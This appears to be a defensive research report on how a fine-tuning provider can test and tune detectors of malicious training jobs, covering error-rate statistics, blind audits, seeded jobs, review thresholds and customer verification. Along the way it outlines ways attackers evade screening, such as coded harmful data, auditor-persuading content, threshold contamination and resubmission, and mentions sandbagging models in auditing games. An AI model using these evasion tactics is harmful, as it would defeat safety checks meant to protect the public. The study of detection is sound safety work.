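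The paper also warns that deliberate contamination can push the false alarm rate above the chosen level. Someone who submitted many very low-scoring jobs would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. Submitting many high-scoring but harmless jobs would raise it, which might let a later attack pass. Counting each customer once would make both tactics harder, though an attacker could open many accounts.

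### How many benign jobs a test needs

Choosing a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.028% takes about 3,600 jobs, but showing that the detector achieves that rate takes about three times as many. If a detector with a false positive rate *f* examines *n* independent benign jobs, it raises no false alert with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

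$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent benign jobs, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,700 | 0.028% |

The first row applies to Egler and colleagues, who audited only five distinct benign models. Even if their agent had flagged none of them, it might still flag up to 45% of legitimate jobs.

A detector needs a false positive rate well below 0.028% to have a good chance of passing the largest test in the table, which requires 10,700 jobs without a false alert. A detector with a true rate of 0.01% would pass only about a third of the time. If the provider allows one false alert, the test needs about 16,900 jobs to support the same conclusion.

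At OpenAI's 2024 volume of roughly 900 tuned models a day, 10,700 jobs would arrive in 12 days, although many would come from the same customers. Specialist jobs would take longer to collect. If they make up 5% of jobs, the provider has to go through about 6,000 jobs to find 300 of them, and finding no false positives among those 300 only shows that the false positive rate for specialists is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.028%, the provider would have to go through about 214,000 jobs.

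A provider can estimate its detector's false positive rate without knowing which customers are innocent by treating every alert as false. This gives an overestimate, since some alerts may be real attacks. With 5 attacks in 10,000 jobs, a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag 1.03% of all jobs, which is very close to the true rate. If the false positive rate were 0.028%, it would flag 0.056%, twice the true rate, but the provider would have only about six alerts to investigate.

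The provider also has to set the threshold before the test begins. Arp and colleagues list tuning thresholds on the test data among the common mistakes in security research, because the same threshold may perform differently on new data. Egler and colleagues chose their threshold of 9 using the same audits from which they reported the detection rate, so both the 56.2% and the 1% could change on new jobs even if the attacks stayed the same.

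### Copies of known attacks

A detector could pass all of these tests without catching a single attack. The most direct way to measure detection is to recreate published attacks, as Egler and colleagues did with eight. A provider can rerun these attacks every time it changes the detector or adds a base model, to see whether the detector now catches fewer of them.

An attack can test a detector only if it works. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced a benchmark of jobs that teach a model to exchange harmful messages in secret code. Its developers dropped two of the more secure codes because the tuned model couldn't produce harmful answers in them. This was correct, since passing a harmless model isn't a detection error. But the developers expect future models to learn more sophisticated codes, so the provider should retry failed attacks on each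 new base model.

Eight attacks are also a small sample of attack methods. Even if they were a random sample and a detector caught all of them every time, it could still miss up to 31% of methods. They aren't a random sample, because researchers publish methods that are new or interesting, while attackers choose methods that work.

Tests on published attacks are more informative about adaptive attackers when the detector fails. Anyone who reads the paper can get past a detector that misses the attack, but if the detector catches it, an attacker can still change the method or look for another. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try data that the auditor can't understand, or data containing messages that persuade the auditor the job is harmless. A test collection should also include attacks made entirely of harmless-looking examples, because *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning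 APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that checks that judge examples one at a time have fundamental limits.

### Withholding a whole family of attacks

Developers can imitate a new attack by withholding one kind of attack until the final test. Withholding only individual examples isn't enough, because a detector that has learned one code may recognise new messages in that code but miss messages in a different code.

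The cipher benchmark tests detectors on whole codes withheld from training. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on each dataset and trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to recognise harmful requests. They trained the probe on four codes and tested it on three others. Its accuracy was 96.8% on a new key for a familiar letter-substitution code, 99.3% on a variant of a familiar code that hides words in poetry, and 99.5% on a code from a family it had not seen. A Claude model instructed to look for coded messages scored 100% on two of the three but only 80.7% on the poetry variant.

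These are good results, but the unseen family resembled the training data. It was a simple substitution code, like three of the four families the probe had trained on. In another experiment, a probe trained only on harmful requests in ordinary language detected the codes poorly, and adding a single family of codes to its training improved it greatly. A detector facing a truly new kind of attack may perform more like the probe that had seen no codes.

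The researchers also measured accuracy per request, not per job, and did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it.

With a collection of eight attacks, a provider could develop the detector on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each attack in turn. The provider should look at the lowest result as well as the average. If the detector caught 60% of the jobs using each of seven attacks when they were withheld, but none using the eighth, its average would be 52.5%, yet an attacker who found the eighth would get through every time.

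Each family of attacks withheld from development gives only one unbiased test, because once the developers have seen the result and improved the detector, that family is part of their development data. Arp and colleagues advise setting the test data aside early and not using it until the final evaluation. Even a withheld attack may have appeared in an auditing agent's training data if it was published, as Egler and colleagues suspected had happened with their agent. A provider can avoid this by testing with unpublished attacks, or with attacks published after the agent's training data ends.

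### A developer's own worst-case models

None of the attacks in Egler's collection was designed to add hazardous knowledge. The closest available examples of that kind are models that developers train to find out how dangerous their own systems could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

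They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. Then they tried to maximize its biology skills by training it with a web browser, and its cybersecurity skills by training it on hacking exercises.

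A version of gpt-oss that had lost only its refusals made it possible to distinguish the model's willingness to answer from its knowledge. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A provider could use the same three versions (released, without refusals, and with added knowledge) to check which change its detector responds to.

The biology training would also make a difficult test because much of the data was ordinary, including public sets of science questions and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A legitimate biotechnology company might upload something similar, so a provider could train benign models on comparable data and see whether the detector tells the two kinds of model apart.

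Wallace and colleagues trained their models to estimate the greatest possible harm, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker on a hosted service might accept a weaker model in return for a less conspicuous job. The attacker may also use different training methods. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system, which few customers could reproduce, and found supervised fine-tuning minimally effective in its brief cybersecurity trials. Catching these models shows that a detector can recognise a large, undisguised increase in ability. To test it against an attacker who adapts, the developer would have to train more models to gain hazardous ability while keeping the risk score low.

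Few organisations could make such models, and OpenAI did not release the weights of the ones it made, so outside researchers can't use them to test a detector. A provider that fine-tunes other companies' models may need the original developer's help.

### Blind tests by a separate team

People who build both the attacks and the detector may unintentionally give the detector hints. A separate team can prevent this by making the test jobs and keeping secret which ones are attacks.

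TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested detectors of hidden backdoors on a large scale, using models made for the purpose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. Research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. Sending out the test models would have been easier, but the organisers decided against it because people could have examined them by hand and solved the problem without a working detector.

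False positives were a major problem throughout the programme because detectors mistook the ordinary errors of badly trained models for backdoors. The test team responded by making its models as accurate as it could and leaving inaccurate ones out of the official sets. This made it clearer whether a detector had found a backdoor, but it also removed some of the hardest benign cases. A provider can't choose its customers' models this way, so its blind test should include benign jobs that produced inaccurate models.

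Large language models are expensive to test on, and they made up only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, or about 1%. Methods that worked for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, so results from the thousands of smaller models are weak evidence of how well a method would screen fine-tuned language models.

In other blind tests, human teams investigate the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team trained models and another had to work out which ones were hiding their abilities. The investigators were not allowed to know how the models had been trained, and they had to report any accidental leak. They were also not allowed to compare the suspect models with one another, because models made by one team may share features that real sandbagging models would not. Fine-tuning tests would benefit from this rule too, since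 one detector of hijacked agents apparently learned to recognise the templates behind its test data. The game also barred investigators from working out which original model they had been given, but that rule should not apply to a provider, because it always has the base model.

According to *AuditBench*, three of four teams in an earlier auditing game found a model's hidden objective. That game measured only detection. A provider's test also has to measure false alarms, so most of the fine-tuning jobs in the test should be benign, and the auditors should not know how many are malicious.

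In a blind test, the auditors can't adapt to the attacks, and the attacking team can adapt to the auditors only if the provider arranges it. The provider could give the team the same information a customer gets after a rejection, then let it revise the job and resubmit. If the detector had an independent 56.2% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker allowed three tries would succeed about 82% of the time. The number of attempts the team needs is therefore more informative than the detection rate on the first attempt. If the team fails, the provider learns only how the detector performs against people with that much skill and time, and a more capable attacker may still get through.

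### Seeded test jobs and airport screening

The tests so far run outside the provider's normal work. A seeded test job is a malicious job that the provider creates and places among real customer jobs, so it tests the whole process, including the people who review alerts. No fine-tuning provider appears to have published results from seeding, but airports have used a similar method for years.

A system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a bag that an airport security officer is checking. The system records whether the officer notices, then immediately tells them it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests,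 in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Officers who found more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the images raised an officer's odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But officers found 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the projected images. Buser and colleagues conclude that the images are useful for comparing officers or tracking performance over time, but an officer who finds 90% of them should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

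Projected images can be too easy to detect because they look unrealistic or because officers have seen them before. Earlier research at another airport found that officers considered about a third of them unrealistic. The airport in the four-year study replaced at least 10% of its images each year but could have kept the rest. Scores rose during the study, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better officers and how much from familiar images.

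A provider that kept submitting the same few malicious datasets would have the same problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of items that represent the threats officers need to find, and pooling results to get a large enough sample. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer gave a reasonably reliable score as long as the images remained difficult, but decisions with consequences for an individual officer needed more. A provider that wants to compare its reviewers will therefore need more than a few seeded jobs for each one.

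The airport inserted images into about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 customer jobs would add 290 seeded ones. Training them would cost about $35,000 at Egler's average of $120 per job, although the provider could store the models and reuse some of them. If the detector caught 56.2% of the 290, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, assuming the jobs were independent. Training only 30 would cost much less, but if the detector flagged 24 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

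Seeding also changes the mix of alerts that reviewers see. In the 10,000-job example, the detector produces about 103 alerts, of which 2.8 are true. The 290 seeded jobs would add 163, so 62% of all alerts would concern an attack, and the provider would have seeded nearly all of these attacks itself. Precision on real customers' jobs would still be 2.7%, and the provider has to exclude the seeded jobs when calculating it.

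Running simulated attacks more often may help reviewers stay attentive. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, which is one reason airports project images of threats onto X-rays of bags. But revealing which alerts are tests is risky. An officer who learns that a bag contains no projected image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe, and a reviewer who learns that an alert isn't a test could make the same mistake about a customer.

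Seeded jobs have to look like customer jobs in every respect the detector or the reviewers can see, including the account's age and payment history. The provider should build complete jobs rather than add harmful examples to a real customer's file, because the additions could damage the customer's model and the mixture might look unnatural. It should also make sure that nobody outside the test can use the resulting models. The provider could also seed benign specialist jobs to measure false alarms. Having written those jobs itself, it would know that any alert on them was false. The airport study couldn't measure false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules.

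Seeded jobs made from a stored library, like the airport's projected images, test the detector only against attacks the provider has thought of. A provider could also hire an outside team to open ordinary accounts and design its own attacks, which would be closer to covert tests. A small number of these would show whether the library overstates the detection rate. If the detector caught 90% of stored attacks but only half of the outside team's, the provider should doubt that it would catch 90% of attacks by real attackers, who can also learn from each failure.

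### Reviewing unflagged jobs at random

A provider might hope to find the attacks it has missed by reviewing a random sample of the jobs it didn't flag. This avoids having to invent attacks, but it rarely works when attacks are rare. Suppose that 3 attacks remain among 9,900 unflagged jobs and the provider reviews 500. Each attack has about a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

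$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{500}{9900}\right)^3 \approx 14\%$$

Reviewers would have to check about 6,250 jobs, or 63% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack, assuming they recognise every attack they see.

Finding nothing in the 500 jobs is also weak evidence that the detector works. The result is compatible with as many as 57 missed attacks among the 9,900. If the detector had caught 3 attacks in the same period, its detection rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

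Reviewers could look instead at jobs that scored just below the threshold, or at new accounts, where attacks may be more common. This would improve their chances of finding an attack, but they would probably miss an attacker who had learned to get a low score from an old account. So a small random sample is still worth including, and Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels on one. If reviewers find an attack, the provider can add it to its test set, where even one real example could reveal a method nobody had thought to recreate.

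## Choosing thresholds and second checks so that alerts can be reviewed

A provider that knows its detector's error rates still has to decide what to do about each alert. The right response depends on how likely the customer is to mean harm and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When an alert justifies a block

Let *p* be the probability that a job is malicious, *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a benign job and *M* the cost of releasing a malicious one. Blocking is a mistake only if the job is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Releasing is a mistake only if the job is malicious, so its expected cost is *pM*. Blocking is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

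$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

Suppose a wrongful block costs $20,000 and a missed attack costs $200,000 (both figures are invented). The provider should then block any job with more than a 9.1% chance of being malicious, even though most jobs near that threshold are benign.

Elkan (2001) makes the same point with credit card fraud in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In his example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because this may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only if it is above about 15%. A fine-tuning provider likewise has reason to block at a lower probability when the base model is stronger or the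 subject more dangerous.

The rule needs a probability, and a risk score of 9 out of 10 doesn't mean a 90% chance that a job is malicious. In the earlier example with 5 malicious jobs in 10,000, a job flagged by Egler's auditing agent at that threshold had a 2.7% chance of being malicious. *M* should include only the harm that blocking would prevent, which excludes any harm an attacker could already do with a free open-weight model.

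### When an alert justifies only a look

At a probability of 2.7%, the provider in this example shouldn't block the job, but having someone review it may be worthwhile. Suppose a review costs $300, and the reviewer recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of benign jobs. The table shows the expected cost of each response at three probabilities.

| Chance that the job is malicious | Release | Review | Block |
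|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022% (the agent raised no alert) | $44 | $1,309 | $19,996 |
| 2.7% (the agent raised an alert) | $5,400 | $2,353 | $19,460 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $20,800 | $10,000 |

The cheapest response is to release the first job, review the second and block the third. Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect tuberculosis and can treat the patient, test first or do neither. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe two thresholds between which a test is worth doing. With *d* for the share of attacks the reviewer recognises, *f* for the share of benign jobs the reviewer wrongly blocks, and *R* for the cost of a review, the equivalent range for a provider is

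$$\frac{fW+R}{fW+dM} < p < \frac{(1-f)W-R}{(1-f)W+(1-d)M}$$

In this example, a review is worthwhile when the probability that a job is an attack is between about 0.8% and 32%. Below that range, the review would cost more than the harm it prevents. Above it, the provider is better off blocking the job immediately, because a reviewer might approve an attack by mistake.

Doctors don't seem to follow the calculated thresholds. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations mostly put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 2–3%, while doctors said they would want a probability of 20–50% before treating. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Reviewers may feel the same about blocking a customer, so a provider should agree on its thresholds before anyone has a particular customer in mind. But the doctors may also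 have considered real drawbacks of treatment that the calculations left out.

### How many false alarms are worth tolerating

If the provider in the example reviewed all of the roughly 103 alerts from 10,000 jobs, the reviews would cost about $31,000. The reviewers would also wrongly block about five customers, which would cost another $100,000. But they would stop 2.2 attacks on average and prevent about $450,000 of harm, so the reviews would be worth the cost even though 97% of the alerts are false.

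The case for tolerating false alarms is much stronger if the possible harm is extreme. A missed attack would cost $200,000 on average if 1 malicious job in 50,000 led to a $10 billion disaster that blocking would have prevented, and $20 million if 1 in 500 did. At the higher figure, the provider should block every job the agent flags without a review, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of attacks would release too many. It should also review every job the agent doesn't flag.

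No one knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, compares policies under seven assumptions about how bad one type of error is relative to the other, with ratios from 0.1 to 9. A fine-tuning provider could do the same over a much wider range and prefer a policy that does reasonably well throughout it.

The argument from extreme harm also has to include in *W*, the cost of a wrongful block, the business lost when customers leave after a false alarm. If that loss raised *W* from $20,000 to $100,000, the threshold for blocking would rise from 9.1% to 33%. A provider could estimate the loss by comparing the retention rates of wrongly flagged customers and similar unflagged ones. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that a company that restricts its models for safety may lose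 ground to competitors that don't.

O'Brien and colleagues also list responses milder than shutting a model down, such as limiting how often customers can use it or filtering its outputs. A provider that hosts its customers' models could release a flagged model with a low usage limit while it investigates. A false positive would then harm the customer less, so the provider could act on a lower probability that the model is hazardous.

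### Reviewers' time and accuracy

So far we have assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of attacks however many alerts they get. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), proper review is possible only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. If each review takes three hours, the 103 alerts from 10,000 jobs need about 310 hours. At OpenAI's 2024 volume of roughly 900 tuned models a day, those jobs arrive in 11 days, so the provider would need about five reviewers working 40 hours a week. If the detector produced 1,000 alerts from the same jobs and the provider hired no more reviewers, each alert would get less than 20 minutes.

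Some evidence suggests that rushed reviewers become lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that patent examiners, who get less time per application after a promotion, then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Erbacher objects that nobody has verified some people's claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, and calls for researchers to study false positives as carefully as they study detected attacks.

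Reviewers may also miss more attacks because attacks are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers when about 1% of all the cases they saw had cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and no patient's care depended on their answers.

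*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual searches. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. The analysis found no evidence that professional searchers were less affected than novices. The effect may be overestimated, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

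In most of these studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases. Our example falls in that range because 2.7% of alerts are true, although only 0.05% of all jobs are malicious. A detector therefore helps reviewers partly by making attacks less rare among the jobs they read. But looking for a tumour or a letter on a screen is very different from spending three hours on a dataset, so the studies' miss rates may not apply to these reviews.

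The seeded test jobs described earlier may reduce this effect, but perhaps only for attacks that resemble the seeded ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter among similar ones. The students missed fewer of the real targets when the researchers added extra trials that contained a target. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A provider that seeds mostly jailbreaks might therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a job that adds hazardous knowledge.

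The closest evidence on reviewing alerts comes from computer security. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. If fine-tuning reviewers are similar, a provider may often reach the right decision but tell the customer to fix the wrong thing. The study did not test how analysts perform when real alarms are rare. Moosmann and colleagues also cite earlier research that found false alarms had no significant effect on a security centre's work, so the harm from many false alarms is still in dispute.

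Using a language model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 5.5 how common errors were, then had it check financial summaries. It nearly always checked either all of them or none, and it switched near the error rate at which checking stopped being worth its stated cost. An AI reviewer that knows attacks are rare might also skip the investigation unless its instructions require one.

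### Adding a second check

A second automatic check can reduce the number of alerts a person has to review. Suppose the first check catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of benign jobs. If 5 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, it flags about 4.5 malicious jobs and 1,000 benign ones. The provider then runs a second check on only the flagged jobs, and that check catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of benign jobs.

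If the two checks make independent errors, the second leaves 2.7 malicious jobs and 10 benign ones. About 21% of the final alerts are then true, up from 0.45% after the first check. However, the two checks together catch 54% of attacks, while the first alone catches 90%.

The next table shows what happens if benign jobs that fool the first check are also more likely to fool the second.

| Share of already flagged benign jobs that the second check flags | Benign jobs left | Malicious jobs left | Precision |
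|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 2.7 | 1.3% |

If the second check also flags 20% of the benign jobs that the first check flagged, its alert only triples the odds that a job is malicious, compared with a 60-fold increase if the two checks' errors were independent. At three hours per review, the work rises from about 38 hours with independent errors to about 610.

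If the second check flags only 1% of all the provider's benign jobs, or about 100 jobs, the 10% row is the worst case, in which the first check has also flagged all of those jobs. If the figure were 20%, the second check would be flagging at least 2% of all benign jobs, which would mean the provider had measured the 1% on an easier set.

Specialist jobs can easily make a second check's false positive rate much higher among the jobs that reach it than among all benign jobs. Suppose the first check flags all 495 benign jobs in biology, chemistry and security, and about 505 of the 9,500 other benign jobs. The second check flags 20% of the specialist jobs and almost none of the others, so its overall false positive rate is 1%. But it flags 99 of the 1,000 benign jobs that reach it, or about 10%, even though the two checks' errors are independent within each group. If it flagged 40% of specialist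 jobs, it would flag about 20% of the benign jobs that reach it. A provider that tested the second check mainly on jobs for shops and office assistants could miss this problem completely.

Two checks that respond to the same feature of a job are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A data reader that reacts to the word "pathogen" and an auditing agent that asks about bioweapons may both flag a vaccine developer. A better second check would measure something different, such as whether the tuned model performs hazardous tasks better than a freely available model does. Whichever second check the provider uses, it shouldn't multiply the two error rates. It can instead run the second check on a few hundred benign jobs that the first has flagged and count how many the second also flags.

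### Separate thresholds by field

A provider can also set a different threshold for each field, since a score of 7 might be normal for a virology job and very unusual for a clothing shop's. In the earlier example of uneven false alerts, the detector flagged 15% of benign specialist jobs and 0.27% of the others. Choosing thresholds that make both rates 1% would reduce false alerts on specialist jobs from 74 to 5 and raise those on the others from 26 to 95.

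But the higher threshold for specialists would also miss more specialist attacks. If all 5 malicious jobs were in these fields and the detection rate there fell from 56.2% to 20%, the detector would catch one attack on average instead of 2.8. Equal false positive rates are fairer to specialists, but the cost rule doesn't generally produce them. Under that rule, the provider acts at the same probability of malice wherever the costs are the same, and at a lower one where a missed attack would do more harm. Specialists could therefore get more false alerts than other customers.

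This requires the provider to measure scores separately in each field. Elkan gives a formula for updating a probability when the base rate changes, but it assumes that benign cases look the same as before. Benign virology jobs look very different from a shop's jobs, and a small provider may have too few of them to set a reliable threshold. An attacker could also hide virology examples in a customer-service dataset to get a threshold meant for ordinary jobs. Assigning the field from the data rather than the customer's description makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

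### Verifying the customer

A check on the customer's identity uses evidence from outside the dataset and the model, so its errors should overlap less with those of the other checks. Suppose 90% of benign specialist customers can show that they belong to an established laboratory with a named person responsible for the work, and 20% of attackers can. Passing this check multiplies the odds that a customer is malicious by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and failing it multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

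A job's 2.7% chance of being malicious would then fall to 0.6% if the customer passes the check and rise to 18% if the customer fails. With the costs used above, the provider should release the job if the customer passes and review it if the customer fails. It still shouldn't block a customer just for failing, because more than four-fifths of those who fail after an alert are innocent.

As with special-access programmes, insiders and account thieves could get past the check, and so could a convincing front company. Approval should therefore expire and cover only a stated kind of work, so that a laboratory approved for plant research can't use it to train a model on human viruses. Verifying identity does make blocks more effective, because blocked users then find it harder to open new accounts, which OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to prevent.

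Among legitimate customers, document checks mostly burden those with little paperwork, such as independent researchers, new companies and laboratories in countries whose records are hard to verify. Some of them also do unusual work that scores high in screening, so even this check isn't fully independent of the others. Customers may also have to reveal confidential projects. Asking for documents only after an alert would spare most customers but delay those who are flagged.

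### Ranking jobs to fit a fixed number of reviews

A provider with a fixed number of reviewers can rank jobs and have the reviewers work from the top until time runs out. Ranking adds no information about any job, but it keeps the workload constant when scores drift or volume grows. The best order is by the expected harm a review would prevent, not by the risk score alone. A job with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm should come before one with a 3% chance of causing $100,000.

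Suppose the provider can review 100 of the roughly 1,004 jobs that the first check flagged. If it picks them at random, it will review 0.45 malicious jobs on average. If it starts with the jobs that the second check also flagged, and the two checks make independent errors, the average rises to about 2.9. But if the second check flags 20% of the benign jobs it receives, both checks will flag about 203 jobs, and reviewing 100 of those will include only 1.3 malicious jobs on average.

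Ranking may also partly reduce the reluctance to report rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, without saying whether a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared, but it returned in a later study that also asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A fine-tuning reviewer eventually has to make that second decision too.

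Customers who retrain often can use up the available review capacity. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives in which 64% of alerts were redundant. Grouping a customer's similar jobs into one review would save time and spare the customer repeated delays, but the provider would still have to check what had changed in each dataset. An attacker could also submit many alarming but harmless jobs to push a real attack further down the review list.

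Reviewing the random sample of unflagged jobs described earlier would also use some of this budget. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar mix of reviews for a US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25. The gain would be much smaller in fine-tuning because attacks are far rarer than payment errors. In the simulation, a flagged case got no second look if the first reviewer failed to correct it, and a provider's review process might have the same weakness.

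The provider also needs a rule for the 904 flagged jobs that nobody reviews. Holding them all would create a backlog that grows with every batch, and nearly all the waiting customers would be innocent. If the two checks make independent errors, about 0.2% of the unreviewed jobs are malicious. That is below the 0.8% at which a review is worthwhile, so the provider can reasonably release them. If the errors are dependent, about 103 of the unreviewed jobs have failed both checks, and about 1.3% of those are malicious. Those jobs are worth reviewing, so the provider needs either more reviewers or a better second check.
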